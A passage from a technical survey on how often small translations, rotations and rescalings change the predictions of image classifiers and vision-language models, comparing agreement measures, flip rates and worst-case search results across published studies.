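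The more predictions change from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct, the more easily a net loss of 20 correct predictions could arise by chance. A report that gives only "no significant change in accuracy" may therefore describe a very stable model or a very unstable one.

Nor does a non-significant result show that the two accuracies are equal. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that anyone who claims equality should state a margin $m$ in advance and test whether the true difference lies within it. The number of items this takes depends on $p_d$, the share of items that change between right and wrong:

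$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

The constants correspond to a 5% error rate on each side of the margin and an 80% chance that the test succeeds if there is no true difference. In the worked example $p_d$ is 12%, so it would take 1,855 images to show that the two accuracies are within 2 points of each other, and about 7,400 to show that they are within 1 point. If there is a small true difference, more images are needed.

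Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed language model and its original on one task. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

### High agreement with poor accuracy

A classifier can also have high agreement and low accuracy. A program that answers "otter" to every picture has perfect agreement under any perturbation, because its output doesn't depend on the input. Its accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, is 0.1%.

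A milder version occurs with real models. Shifman and Weiss measured accuracy and one-pixel agreement under crop shifts for AFC, the network that is exactly stable under cyclic shifts, and for DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 was more accurate (84.11% versus 74.91%), but AFC had higher agreement (99.05% versus 97.60%).

The gap in agreement is larger than the sampling error, which is about 1.1 points for 1,000 images per model. The gap in accuracy is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Shifman and Weiss quote the AFC developers' accuracy figure of 82.11%, measured on all 50,000 validation images. DINOv2 leads that figure by only 2 points.

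Although AFC has higher agreement than DINOv2, it is not necessarily right both before and after a shift on more images. A model is right both times on at least $A(0) - (1 - G)$ of the images, because at worst every changed prediction goes from right to wrong. For DINOv2 this minimum is 84.11 − 2.40 = 81.71%. AFC can be right both times on at most 74.91%, its accuracy before the shift. The comparison is rough, because the paper measures accuracy on one random sample of 1,000 images and agreement on another, chosen so that the object stays in view. If we used the developers' figure of 82.11% for AFC's accuracy instead, AFC's maximum would exceed DINOv2's minimum, and the comparison would not show which model is right both times more often.

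*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a similar reversal within one network design, VGG-19. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, reduced the error on unaltered ImageNet images from 27.6% to 25.8% and also reduced errors on corrupted images, but made predictions less stable under small perturbations.

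### Other measures of stability

Researchers use several alternatives to prediction agreement. Three of them need more than the counts in the worked example.

| Measure | Quantity | Worked example | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | labels equal to the reference prediction | 82% | no |
| Agreement among initially correct images | kept / (kept + lost) | 91.25% | yes |
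| Cohen's kappa on right and wrong | match in correctness, beyond chance | 0.64 | yes |
| Flip rate | label changes between frames, relative to AlexNet | needs sequences | no |
| Mean absolute change | shift in the top class's probability | needs probabilities | no |
| Effective invariance | agreement weighted by confidence | needs probabilities | no |

**Agreement among initially correct images** measures how often a model that classifies an image correctly still does so after the image moves. It excludes images the model got wrong at first, where predictions are least stable; in the worked example, agreement among those is only 45%. The measure can also favour weak models. If a model recognises only the easiest images, its score is based on those alone, while a better model's score includes harder ones.

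**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the question of whether people and networks make errors on the same images. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Two independent observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would match by chance on a share $c_{exp}$, and kappa is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

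$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

In the worked example, the "observers" are the same model before and after the rotation. They match on 730 + 90 + 60 = 880 images, so $c_{obs}$ is 0.88. The match rate expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.668, which gives a kappa of 0.64. This version counts a change from one wrong label to another as a match, so it misses the changed predictions on 60 images. A kappa well above zero is also to be expected here, because independence is a very low standard for one model's answers to two nearly identical pictures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure by using the probabilities that each model assigns, not just whether its top answer is right.

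One can also compute kappa on the labels themselves. If a model spreads its predictions evenly over 1,000 classes, chance agreement is 0.1%, and an agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.82. With ten classes the kappa is 0.80, and with two it is 0.64. The correction therefore matters when there are few classes but hardly at all for ImageNet. Kappa can also be used to detect the program that always answers "otter", because its chance agreement is 100% and kappa becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

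**The flip rate** comes from ImageNet-P, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet validation images. Each image starts a sequence of more than 30 frames in which a perturbation progresses in small steps, such as a slide of one pixel per frame. For movements, the flip probability is the share of frames whose predicted label differs from that of the previous frame. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean image because the frames have no natural order. The flip rate is a classifier's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

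Comparing neighbouring frames can give a very different result from comparing each frame with the original. Suppose 30 frames follow the original. If the label changes at the first of them and never changes back, there is one flip in 30 comparisons, a flip probability of 3.3%, but no frame agrees with the original label. If the label changes for a single frame and then returns, there are two flips, or 6.7%, but 96.7% of frames agree with the original. The flip probability therefore measures flicker, which matters for video, but is a poor guide to whether the label has drifted away from the original.

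Dividing each flip probability by AlexNet's makes different perturbations comparable but hides how often predictions change. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a mean flip rate of 58.0%. This means that, averaged over ten perturbations, its flip probability was 58% of AlexNet's, not that 58% of its labels changed.

Papers also use "consistency" for Zhang's measure, which compares the predictions at two random shifts of the same image. Suppose an image gets its reference label at 80% of shifts and one other label at the remaining 20%. Agreement with the reference prediction is then 80%, but two random shifts agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. Definitions of "flip" also vary. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, which would give 12% in the worked example instead of 18%. On their multiple-choice benchmarks, including changes from one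 wrong answer to another would have raised the figures by 20 to 40%.

**Mean absolute change** is the average size of the change in the probability of the class originally ranked first. Azulay and Weiss use it to check for near-ties. When they moved small pictures by one pixel on a black background, the network VGG16 changed its label 18% of the time, but the mean absolute change was 0.06. For ResNet50, the figures were 20% and 0.086.

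The measure depends on how confident a model's probabilities are. Suppose two classes have scores of 4 and 2, and a shift reverses them. The probability of the original top class drops from 0.88 to 0.12, a change of 0.76. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves every label unchanged, but the same shift then changes the probability by only 0.10. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to use probabilities when comparing models.

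**Effective invariance** combines labels and probabilities. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, define it for one image as

$$EI = \begin{cases} \sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t} & \text{if the label stays the same} \\ 0 & \text{if it flips} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ are the top probabilities before and after the perturbation. The score for a model is the average over all images. An average of 0.6 could come from a model that never flips but has a confidence of 0.6, or from a fully confident model that flips 40% of the time.

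They argue that distances between the two sets of probabilities can rank cases wrongly. In their illustration, two models keep their labels, but the confident one gets an EI of 0.630 and the unsure one gets 0.112. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, gives the unsure model the better (lower) score, 0.019 against 0.076. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The unsure model's output did change less, so it is closer to being strictly invariant. EI also rises with confidence, which makes it more useful for predicting accuracy.

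### Estimating accuracy without labels

A tester can measure agreement without true labels, so pictures from a camera already in use will do. If agreement on those pictures is 97%, the upper limit derived above guarantees that the perturbation changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points in either direction. The tester would still not know the accuracy itself, which could be 95% or 5%.

In practice, stable models tend to be accurate. Deng, Gould and Zheng compared 150 ImageNet models on the ordinary validation images and on seven other test sets, including sketches, artworks and blurred photographs. After stretching the accuracy scale near 0 and 100%, they found a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 between EI under rotation and accuracy on the four sets for which they give figures, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the correlation was strong on the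 ordinary images, at −0.86, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on the three harder sets. Plain prediction agreement followed accuracy more closely than the divergence did, but less closely than EI on the harder sets.

The drop in accuracy under rotation was also a poor indicator of unstable predictions on the harder sets, probably because a model that recognises few of the images has little accuracy to lose. A model that gets only 5% of the sketches right can lose at most 5 percentage points, however often its predictions change.

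The rotations were quarter and half turns, which avoid interpolation, so the results do not directly cover turns of a few degrees. A correlation across 150 models of very different quality also does not show that EI can rank two models of similar accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, ResNet-50 networks trained with heavy data augmentation did not follow the trend. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be invariant may not follow it either. AFC is designed to be invariant to translations, and its agreement would wrongly suggest that it is more accurate than DINOv2.

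Estimating a model's actual accuracy is harder than ranking models. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) used a related method, training networks both to classify an image and to recognise whether it had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The tester turns the images, so the correct rotation is always known. Across 500 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.977. They fitted a straight line to these results and used it to estimate classification accuracy on new images from rotation accuracy.

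For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the estimated accuracy was 91.89% and the true accuracy was 88.15%. On three collections of ordinary photographs with 12 classes, the typical error was 2.7 points. Errors this large may be acceptable for a first warning that a model is failing in a new setting, but they are larger than the 2-point fall in the worked example. The method also needs labelled images to fit the line, and a network with a second output that predicts the rotation.

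Agreement can instead help decide which images a person should check. In the worked example, the reference prediction was wrong for 110 of the 180 images whose prediction changed. Checking those 180 would find 55% of the model's original errors, compared with about 18% for a random selection of the same size. It would miss the 90 images that got the same wrong label both times, so this method is less useful when more of a model's errors are stable.

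## How often does a tiny change alter the prediction?

Most of the classifiers that researchers have tested change their label for 2 to 7% of ordinary photographs when the image moves by one pixel. People also cite figures of 30% and 40% from the same experiments, but the 30% figure applies to small pictures in a large frame, and the 40% figure doesn't measure label changes.

### One-pixel changes in early networks

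Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks, three from the software package Keras and three from PyTorch, on 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. In each of four tests, they made two versions of every image that differed by a one-pixel shift or change in size, and checked whether the network gave both the same label.

| Protocol | First picture | Change in the second picture |
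|---|---|---|
| Crop | a random square from the photograph, resized to 224 by 224 pixels | the square moves diagonally by one pixel |
| Black frame | the photograph, shrunk to 100 pixels on its shorter side, at a random place in a black 224-pixel frame | the small photograph moves by one pixel |
| Filled frame | the small photograph in a frame filled with colours blended from nearby pixels | the small photograph moves by one pixel |
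| Resizing | the small photograph in a black frame | the small photograph grows by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 |

The crop protocol moves the square by one pixel before resizing, so the network's input shifts by half a pixel if the square is 448 pixels wide and by two pixels if it is 112. The framed protocols keep the whole photograph in view but produce unusual pictures, because a square photograph shrunk to 100 pixels wide fills only a fifth of the frame.

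The table gives the share of images whose label changed, for the two protocols that Azulay and Weiss ran on both packages.

| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black frame, PyTorch | Black frame, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | 6.8% | not tested | 19% | not tested |

The often-quoted 30% applies to small pictures placed in a larger frame, where the Keras version of ResNet50 changed its label 29% of the time. The PyTorch version did so on 20% of the framed pictures and 6.1% of the crops. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on each rate is less than 3 percentage points, so the 8-point difference between the two versions on crops is too large to be due to chance. It probably comes from how each version was trained or how each package prepares its images. A flip rate therefore describes one trained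 model rather than a whole architecture.

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, objects that the framed test images differ from the training images in more than position. The networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which had no padding and had not lost detail from shrinking. The objection is fair, but the frame alone can't account for the flips, because both pictures in a pair have the same kind of frame. The one-pixel change must flip the label. At most, the frame lowers the network's confidence enough for one pixel to change its answer. The 20% is best read as a rate for unfamiliar pictures, and the 6.1% as a rate for ordinary ones.

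On the crops, the probability that the PyTorch ResNet50 gave to its original top class changed by 0.04 on average. That average includes the 94% of images that kept their label, so it doesn't show whether the top two classes were nearly tied in the images whose label changed.

### Shifts of one to nine pixels in newer models

Shifman and Weiss ran a similar test on newer models, using crop shifts. They tested ResNet50, DINOv2, small and large versions of ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional design than ResNet50), and OpenCLIP, an openly available model trained to match about two billion images with their captions. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label changed under a random shift.

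| Model | Accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74 | 5.50 | 6.87 | 7.58 | 8.40 |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.29 | 3.90 | 5.36 | 6.28 | 7.21 |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.47 | 2.08 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.67 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 5.56 | 7.47 | 8.53 | 9.46 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 2.40 | 3.34 | 3.79 | 4.13 |

The one-pixel rate for ResNet50 is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found with crops, even though the two teams chose and resized their images differently. The best newer models change their predictions less than half as often as ResNet50.

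Shifting an image by nine pixels changes the prediction only 1.5 to 1.9 times as often as shifting it by one pixel. A likely reason is that a minority of images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance changes the predicted label, while the rest lie far from any boundary. If the random shifts behind the nine-pixel figure include shorter ones, that figure may also understate the effect of a full nine-pixel shift.

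### What the 40% counts

In their abstract, Shifman and Weiss write that a one-pixel translation can significantly change the representation of about 40% of the test images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The representation is the list of several hundred or more numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a label. To decide whether a change was significant, they compared the test image with 1,300 other images of the same class and found the one with the most similar representation. If a different image was the most similar after the shift, they counted the change as significant.

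They also counted separately for a random one-pixel shift and for the most damaging one. The next table gives all four percentages.

| Model | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Neighbour changes, random shift | Neighbour changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.50 | 13.55 | 24.04 | 53.67 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.90 | 10.21 | 16.91 | 40.84 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.08 | 5.65 | 13.67 | 34.42 |
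| OpenCLIP | 5.56 | 14.63 | 18.02 | 42.99 |
| DINOv2 | 2.40 | 6.55 | 15.23 | 37.58 |

The "approximately 40%" figure comes from the last column for OpenCLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 changed its label on about 6.5% of images under the same worst-case shift and on 2.4% under a random shift.

Nearest neighbours are a very sensitive test. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a negligible change in the representation can put a different one first. Shifman and Weiss defend the measure on the grounds that many systems use a model's representation directly, for searching or for tasks other than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and that a stable label on one task doesn't guarantee a stable representation. The last column is therefore useful to someone building an image search engine, but it is weak evidence of how often a classifier changes its answer.

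But a label change can be more than a harmless switch between two nearly tied labels. Shifman and Weiss cut 32 crops from one photograph of a golf ball, sliding the window sideways each time. DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" jumped up and down between crops that look nearly identical.

### Does more data solve the problem?

Some researchers expect a model to become robust by itself if its training data are large and varied enough. Shifman and Weiss cite two papers as examples of this view. Gunasekar's is the weaker example, because it mentions the idea only in an aside that helps to justify studying small datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet). In very large datasets, Gunasekar wrote, "accuracy/robustness might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". (Model priors are assumptions built into a network's design, such as the shared filters of a convolutional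 network.) The study varied the network design and the data augmentation but did not test the effect of dataset size.

Gunasekar also defines robustness differently, as average accuracy on shifted test images, which the study treats as more practical than requiring the same output after every shift. A network that learned a separate cat detector for each position in the image would do well on this measure. So would a network for which a shift makes some correct predictions wrong and an equal number of wrong predictions correct.

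Radford and colleagues (2021) had much more evidence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the dataset in question, by choosing the class name that best fits the image. Radford and colleagues conclude that large-scale pre-training, together with zero-shot and few-shot testing on a broad range of tasks, "promotes the development of more robust systems".

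Radford and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on seven other datasets, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and the other datasets by up to 75%. When the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's representations using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other datasets fell slightly. Higher accuracy on ImageNet therefore doesn't explain CLIP's robustness by itself.

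None of the seven datasets tests a shift of a few pixels. The two video datasets come closest, because one of their scoring rules counts an answer as correct only if the model is also right on neighbouring frames. The paper averages that score with ordinary accuracy, so readers can't see stability separately. Radford and colleagues listed CLIP's large and diverse training data and its use of captions as possible explanations, but did not claim to have found the cause.

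*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness by comparing models trained with and without them on the same ImageNet pictures. The models trained with captions were no more robust, and neither kind came close to the original CLIP. This suggests that the training data explains CLIP's robustness, although it leaves open whether the amount or the variety of data matters.

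Two other studies tested CLIP on geometric changes, and their results favoured it. *SI-Score* (2021) compared CLIP models with a standard ResNet-50 on artificial images, made by pasting objects onto backgrounds at chosen positions, angles and sizes. The CLIP models kept more of their accuracy when the object was rotated, and one of them was slightly better when the object moved. Results for size were mixed, and CLIP may have done better on small objects and ResNet-50 on medium ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) applied one rotation and one translation to 33,000 images with altered backgrounds, and CLIP lost little or no accuracy.

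These results are compatible with the flips that Shifman and Weiss measured, because both studies report accuracy, which can hold steady while labels change.

The evidence that more training data improves agreement is weak. OpenCLIP was trained on more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains, yet its one-pixel flip rate is the same as ResNet50's. However, Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy by looking up the most similar training images instead of training a final classification layer, and if they obtained its labels the same way, this could account for some of the flips. ConvNeXt-L, by contrast, is as stable as DINOv2 within the margin of error, and about twice as stable as the small ConvNeXt. In this group of five, more accurate models tend to flip less, whatever their training data. (AFC is an exception, as it is less accurate than DINOv2 but more stable.)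 Larger and better models flip roughly half as often as ResNet50, but none has a flip rate near zero.

### Shrinking the image

For changes of scale, the broadest comparison is a single-author preprint from September 2026. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested 20 classifiers from seven families on ImageNet's validation images at smaller and smaller sizes. If $A(s)$ is a model's accuracy at relative size $s$, and $A(1)$ its accuracy at full size, the "characteristic scale" is

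$$S_c = \min\left\{s : \frac{A(s)}{A(1)} \ge \tau\right\}$$

$S_c$ is the smallest size at which the model still keeps a fraction $\tau$ of its original accuracy. A smaller $S_c$ means the model tolerates more shrinking.

More accurate models had a smaller characteristic scale, with a correlation of −0.890. The fitted line, $S_c = 1.639 - 1.282\,A(1)$, predicts an $S_c$ of 0.74 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.56 for one with 84%. Adding the number of parameters to the equation raised the explained share of the variation only from 79.2% to 79.3%. The correlation also held when Kirupakaran left out any one family of models, which matters because the 20 models include five ResNets and five EfficientNets that are hardly independent of one another.

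Kirupakaran found a correlation of −0.003 between models' tolerance of small changes and the stability of their internal representations. With only 20 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

The preprint calls the threshold $\tau$ "predefined" but never gives its value, so an $S_c$ of 0.56 could mean that a model keeps 95% of its accuracy at 56% of full size, or only 50%. The preprint also doesn't explain how it feeds the shrunken image to the network. If the program enlarges the image back to the normal input size, the test measures loss of detail rather than object size.

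Kirupakaran predicts each model's $S_c$ from its accuracy, subtracts this from the observed $S_c$, and interprets a positive difference as greater tolerance than expected. This contradicts the preprint's own definition, under which a larger $S_c$ means that the model needs a larger image, so a positive difference means less tolerance. The preprint singles out the transformer Swin-T (+0.057) as the most tolerant model for its accuracy, but it is the least tolerant by this measure, and MobileNetV2 (−0.055) is the most. This error doesn't affect the main correlation, which Kirupakaran interprets correctly.

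The study also tests large reductions in image size and measures only accuracy. It supports the idea that better classifiers handle small images better, but it cannot show how often a 1% reduction changes the predicted label.

### Rotation

Average-case results for rotation are older and coarser. Engstrom and colleagues combined random rotations with shifts, which lowered their standard ImageNet network's accuracy by about 13 points, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) plotted accuracy against the angle for a range of networks. Accuracy fell as the angle grew and was lowest at 90 degrees, except for the Noisy Student EfficientNets, which stayed very accurate when the whole image was rotated. The paper suggests this may be because they had trained on rotated images.

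For current models, the closest result to a curve of prediction changes against rotation angle measures changes in representations instead. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated printed and handwritten characters and measured how similar the output stayed from a model's encoder, the part that turns an image into a representation. Up to about 30 degrees, the representations from CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL remained very similar to the originals. At larger angles the similarity declined, most steeply for DINOv2. Predictions can still change when representations are very similar, and black characters on white paper are very different from photographs.

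*What DINO saw* (2026) compared cyclic shifts with quarter turns. The researchers transformed an image, computed its representation, undid the transformation on the representation, and used a simple classifier to label each part of the image by kind of object. The score is the average overlap between the labeled and true regions, where 1 is perfect. They also tested a modified DINOv2 that encodes positions differently.

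| Model | Unaltered | Cyclic shift | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.456 |
| Modified DINOv2 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.445 |

A shift barely lowers the score here, while a quarter turn lowers it by about 40%. The paper describes the modified model as generally more robust, but that model did slightly worse than the original under the quarter turn. The scores are averaged over whole images and over the dataset, so they can hide changes in individual regions.

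No one seems to have published a curve of label agreement under rotations of a few degrees for encoders released since 2025, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. It is also unclear whether small shifts change these encoders' predictions less often than they change DINOv2's.

### Vision-language models

With vision-language models, a tester can count changed answers in the same way as changed labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this with cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, rotations by 30 degrees in either direction, and shrinking to 0.9 of the original size. Their main test set was NaturalBench, a deliberately difficult collection that pairs each question with two images that have different answers. In the table, "answers" is the percentage of all altered images that received a new answer, and "images" is the percentage of original images for which at least one alteration changed the answer.

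| Model | Shifts, answers | Shifts, images | Rotations, answers | Rotations, images | Shrinking with a border, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 | 14 | 30 | 9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 | 6 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

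The "images" figures depend on how many alterations the testers tried. They used eight shifts but only two rotations, so shifts had four times as many chances to change an answer. GPT-4o's changes under shifts were concentrated on a minority of images. At a rate of 8% per shift, changes that fell on images at random would have affected about half of all images at least once, but only 19% were affected.

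GPT-4o's rate is 8% under all three kinds of alteration. This could be a coincidence, or some of its answers may change for reasons unrelated to the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling where they could, but models that run on a company's servers don't always repeat their answers exactly. Asking the same question twice about each unaltered image would show how much of the 8% comes from this variation. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are based on only 560 images, and the developers of both models have since released newer ones.

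Some predictions change even when the model is not close to a tie. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether an image showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the image was shifted two pixels to the left. Its probabilities swung widely from one small shift to the next instead of staying near one half. Answers that change are also less likely to be correct. The same model was right on 79% of all NaturalBench questions and on 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under the visual changes. Its accuracy on the rest was therefore roughly 56%, little better than guessing between two options.

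#### Questions about what is in the picture

Many of these questions require more than a label, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on SeedBench, another test set, by question type. Each percentage is the share of images for which at least one alteration changed the answer.

| Question type | Shifts | Rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Scene as a whole | 14 | 9 |
| Identity of an object | 16 | 13 |
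| Spatial relation | 23 | 16 |
| Location of an object | 26 | 18 |
| Number of objects | 31 | 19 |
| Text in the image | 31 | 19 |

Answers to questions about an object's identity, the type closest to image classification, are more stable than answers about counting or position. Even so, the answer changed for one in six images under at least one shift of 16 pixels or less.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also rotated images through the full circle in steps of 30 degrees. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate questions whose answers depend on orientation from those whose answers do not. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should. But a considerable number of answers to the other questions, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit, also changed.

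*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also checked whether the instability arose because the image changes had altered the correct answers. Its tests included shifts, padding and a 30-degree rotation, which the researchers acknowledge can affect questions about spatial relations. When they altered only the pixel values, leaving every object in place, answers changed at a comparable rate, so altered spatial relations cannot be the whole explanation.

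Newer models appear to do well at simply naming objects. Qiu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of images that included rotated ones, and asked them to name the main object. All six named it correctly in every pair of photographs. But the test was easy, because there were only seven possible answers, the rotations were quarter and half turns, and each rotated image was shown next to an upright one. A model could name the object from the upright image alone, so this result doesn't show that it would recognise the rotated image by itself.

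#### Questions about the transformation

Qiu and colleagues also asked the same models whether rotating the first image could produce the second. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On photographs, GPT-5.2 reached 99.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% because it answered "no" almost every time. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 fell to 75.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.9%.

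They ran a similar test for size, in which the models judged whether a full-size character and a smaller one were the same. All six models were right at least 98% of the time on printed Latin letters, but the best score on the 50 scripts was 82.6%. In both sets, some characters were shrunk to a tenth of their size, which removes much of their shape. Familiarity with the Latin script seems to have made up for the missing detail.

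Other tests measure whether a model can work out a rotation. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the rotation of every upright image and 72% of the upside-down ones, but only 30% of those turned by 90 degrees and 44% of those turned by 270. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), many models could read text both upright and upside down, but could not predict from the upright version what it would look like after a half turn.

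An image classifier can label a guitar correctly at any angle without identifying the angle. A model's failure to distinguish a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one is therefore not evidence that its labels are unstable.

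## How bad is the worst case, and can it be bounded?

Researchers approach worst-case accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation in a range, from two sides. A search can find failures but may miss some, so the accuracy that remains after a search is an upper limit. A mathematical proof that no perturbation in the range changes the label covers only the images for which the proof succeeds, so it gives a lower limit:

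$$A_{\text{proved}} \;\le\; A_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; A_{\text{search}}$$

### Searching 775 transformations per image

For each image, Engstrom and colleagues combined 31 angles of up to 30° in either direction with 25 shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. The largest shifts were 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for the 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet pictures. The table gives the accuracy of their standard models in per cent. "Random" means one randomly drawn transformation per image.

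| Dataset | Unaltered | Random | Grid search | Initially correct images that survive the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 41 |

The last column is the grid accuracy divided by the accuracy on unaltered images. The grid includes the unaltered image itself, so every image classified correctly across the whole grid was also correct at the start. On ImageNet, 59% of the initially correct images are misclassified at one or more points on the grid.

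Within these ranges, rotation reduces accuracy more than translation does, and combining them reduces it most. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search was 60.42% with translations alone and 44.98% with rotations alone. On MNIST, the figures were 89.80% and 70.98%, so at most 39% of the digits fail under translation alone or rotation alone, while 74% fail under combinations of the two. At least 35% of the digits therefore fail only under combinations on the grid, and testing each transformation separately would miss these failures.

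### Random tries, gradients and the full grid

A grid search needs 775 runs of the network per image, so Engstrom and colleagues also tried two methods that take less computation. In "worst of 10", they drew ten random transformations for each image and kept the one on which the model did worst. In the gradient search, they started from a random transformation and took up to 200 steps, using calculus at each step to find which small change of angle and position would increase the loss fastest. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label.

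| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps found barely more failures than a single random draw, and on CIFAR-10 they found slightly fewer. This is surprising because gradient search is the standard, reliable way to find damaging changes to pixel values.

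Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images to see why the gradient search had failed. The surfaces had many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if the loss there is too small to change the predicted label. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

The small number of parameters makes this worse. A 299-by-299 colour image has about 268,000 pixel values to adjust, and changing at least one of them will probably still increase the loss. With only an angle and two shifts to adjust, the search may get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is low. The gradient is also accurate only for small changes. A corner of such an image moves by about 3.7 pixels per degree of rotation, so after a turn of 0.3° the program is already blending a different set of pixels there,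 and the gradient it computed before the turn may no longer apply.

A weak search for the worst case makes a model look more robust than it is. Testing the ImageNet network only with gradients would have given a worst-case accuracy of 63%, twice the figure from the grid. Random draws and grids work better and are also easier to carry out, because they need only the model's outputs, while a gradient search needs access to its internals.

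### The failures concentrate in certain images

If every image had the same 63.39% chance of being labelled correctly after each random transformation, independently of the other draws, the share that survived ten draws would be

$$0.6339^{10} \approx 0.010$$

or about 1%. The measured figure was 47.83%. Failures are therefore far from independent, and the same images tend to fail again and again.

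Part of the gap comes from the 24% of images that the network mislabels before any transformation. If those stay wrong throughout, the remaining images are right after 83.5% of random transformations on average. If the draws were independent, accuracy after ten draws would then be 12%. That is still only a quarter of the measured figure, so the images the network initially labels correctly must differ a great deal in how fragile they are.

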